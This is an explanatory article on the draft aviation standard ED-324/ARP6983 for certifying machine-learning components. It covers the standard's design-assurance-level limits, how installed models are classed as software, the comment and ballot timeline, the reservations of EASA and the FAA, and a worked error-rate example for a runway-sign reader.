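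The cap also limits harm less reliably than it seems to. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that a catastrophic failure requires DAL A in a large passenger aircraft but may require only DAL C in many small ones. A network that could cause a light aircraft to crash might therefore fall within the first issue. The committee set the cap because the technology is new, and that reason applies equally to light aircraft, even though there are good reasons to ask for less work on a small aircraft with few people on board.

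### "Once deployed, an ML model is software"

One of the Draft 7 slides reads "Once deployed, an ML model is software". According to the slide, the model is then either correct and qualified, even if it has open problem reports, or incorrect and not qualified. An open problem report records a known problem that the developer has not resolved by the time it seeks approval.

On this view, a model's classification changes during its life. While it is learning, it belongs to a distinct technology with its own rules for data and training, and once installed it is ordinary software. ISO/PAS 8800 also combines these views, but applies them to different parts of a system at the same time. The committee's approach is practical because the existing rules on releasing and changing software can apply to the finished model, so nobody has to rewrite DO-178C.

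The same slide describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A model can make mistakes and still be simply correct if its requirement includes the error rate. For example, a sign reader that must find 95% of signs is correct even if it misses 1 in 20. The weight estimator is also correct in this sense, although almost every estimate is slightly wrong.

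But the verdict depends on a sample. Suppose a team tests its sign reader on 150 signs and the network finds 144, or 96%. A network with a true detection rate of only 93% would find at least 144 in about 9% of such tests. "Correct" then means that the team has reasonable confidence in the result, which is weaker than the usual engineering meaning. Valot and colleagues accept this, and write that trust in such software requires more than a "passed" status.

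Open problem reports are also difficult to apply. In ordinary software, a wrong output usually reveals a defect that engineers can describe and perhaps fix. But when a sign reader misses a single sign in service, it may not break any requirement, so there is nothing to report. If it misses every sign of one type, most engineers would call that a defect, even if the overall miss rate remained acceptable.

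The most serious problem is in the safety assessment of the whole system, where ordinary software has no failure rate. If engineers treat an installed network the same way, they may leave its error rate out of the calculation, even though it could be thousands of times higher than any hardware failure rate in the system. The statement is a good rule for approving and controlling the finished model, but it is a poor guide to how the model fails.

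EUROCAE hasn't settled on one description. Its committee web page, *WG-114*, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. This doesn't fit the frozen models in the first issue very well. The weight estimator even clears its memory before each estimate, so earlier flights can't affect the result.

The slides also treat the supporting hardware, such as sensors and graphics processors, as "random hardware", which presumably means engineers assess it by its failure rates. That suits hardware that wears out, but EASA is concerned that the parts of a graphics processor can interfere with one another, which is a design problem with no natural failure rate per hour.

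### 1,800 comments and a moving date

The committee first called the American version AS6983, using SAE's prefix for an aerospace standard, but it later became ARP6983, an aerospace recommended practice. The title has also become more modest. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called it a "Process Standard" for products "Implementing AI", whereas EUROCAE now lists "Development and Assurance considerations" for systems that use machine learning. Being only a recommended practice need not limit the document's use, because aircraft makers routinely use ARP4754, which has the same status.

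In December 2023, about 40 members met at the aircraft maker Embraer in Brazil, and more than 100 others joined online, to review draft 5B. SAE Update (2024) reported that the committee had made excellent progress in resolving conflicting views and aimed to make its first issue a "minimum viable product". In mid-2024, the object-detection team expected a public version in the second quarter of 2025.

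Reviewers submitted more comments than this timetable allowed for. SAE's first ballot ended on 7 April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened the draft to public comment for 45 days on 1 August and also received extensive comments. At that point, the committee planned to hold a second SAE ballot in March 2026 and aimed to publish in June. EUROCAE has since moved the date to the third quarter of 2026, according to its annual report.

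The current target date for ED-324 is 31 December 2026. EUROCAE still listed it as a draft ahead of a committee meeting due on 7 December. If the committee meets the target, the standard will appear about a year and a half later than the object-detection team expected. The reports on human factors and information security have the same target date. Three others, on worked examples, supporting information and reinforcement learning, are due by 30 June 2027.

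### What the two agencies want from it

*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for running neural networks, predicts that regulators will recognise ED-324 as a means of compliance. Both agencies take part in the committee's work but, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, have reservations.

EASA is mainly worried about time, because it needs the standard for its own AI rules. Its first proposal for those rules, in November 2025, already referred to the draft. EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to cover both aircraft and air traffic management, covers a constituent from beginning to end, and reflects a wide range of industry practice drawn from several real uses. The last condition may be the hardest to check at first, since the committee plans to publish its worked examples six months after the standard.

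The FAA objects that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The slides for the FAA meeting describe the approach as "performance-based", which may be partly a reply to this objection. The weight estimator suggests that a company could satisfy both sides. Its requirements are measurable, and because the installed model gave the same answers as the trained one on the test data, the measurements apply to both models. A company that used an error budget would have only an upper limit for the installed model's error, so the FAA could reasonably ask it to repeat the measurements on the flight computer.

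### The runway-sign reader at DAL C and DAL B

The sign reader that warns the pilot and applies the brakes is a DAL C system with frozen networks trained on labelled images, so it falls within the first issue of ED-324. Dmitriev and colleagues used two networks and a program that compares their answers. Under ED-324, the team would have to decide whether to put both networks in one constituent or give each its own. If both were in one constituent, the team could write a requirement for the pair, such as a limit on how often both may make the same mistake. If each had its own, the system engineers would have to show that the networks fail independently.

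In the original project, the second network made up for the DO-178C objectives that a single network couldn't meet. Under ED-324, evidence about data and training can replace some of the evidence DO-178C requires, so one network might be enough for approval. The team would then decide whether to keep the second network based on how much safer it makes the aircraft.

That depends on the error rate. Suppose the aircraft passes ten "do not enter" signs per flight hour, the pilot overlooks 1 in 10,000, and the sign reader misses 1 in 20:

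10 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ signs per hour that both miss

For large aircraft, authorities commonly expect failures in the class that leads to DAL C to occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). On these figures, the system's failure rate is five times that limit, and the sign reader would have to find 99% of signs instead of 95% to meet it. Engineers who treated the installed network as software without a failure rate would not make this calculation.

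The version that taxis a large aircraft without a pilot needs at least DAL B, so its developer can't use ED-324. The developer could add a conventional system, built to DAL B, that tracks the aircraft's position and stops it before any runway on the airport map. EASA won't accept less rigorous work on a network just because the network is part of a larger system, so the conventional system would probably have to keep the aircraft safe by itself. It could do that for runways on the map, but not in situations the map doesn't cover, such as a taxiway closed that morning and marked with a temporary sign, where the aircraft would most need the network.
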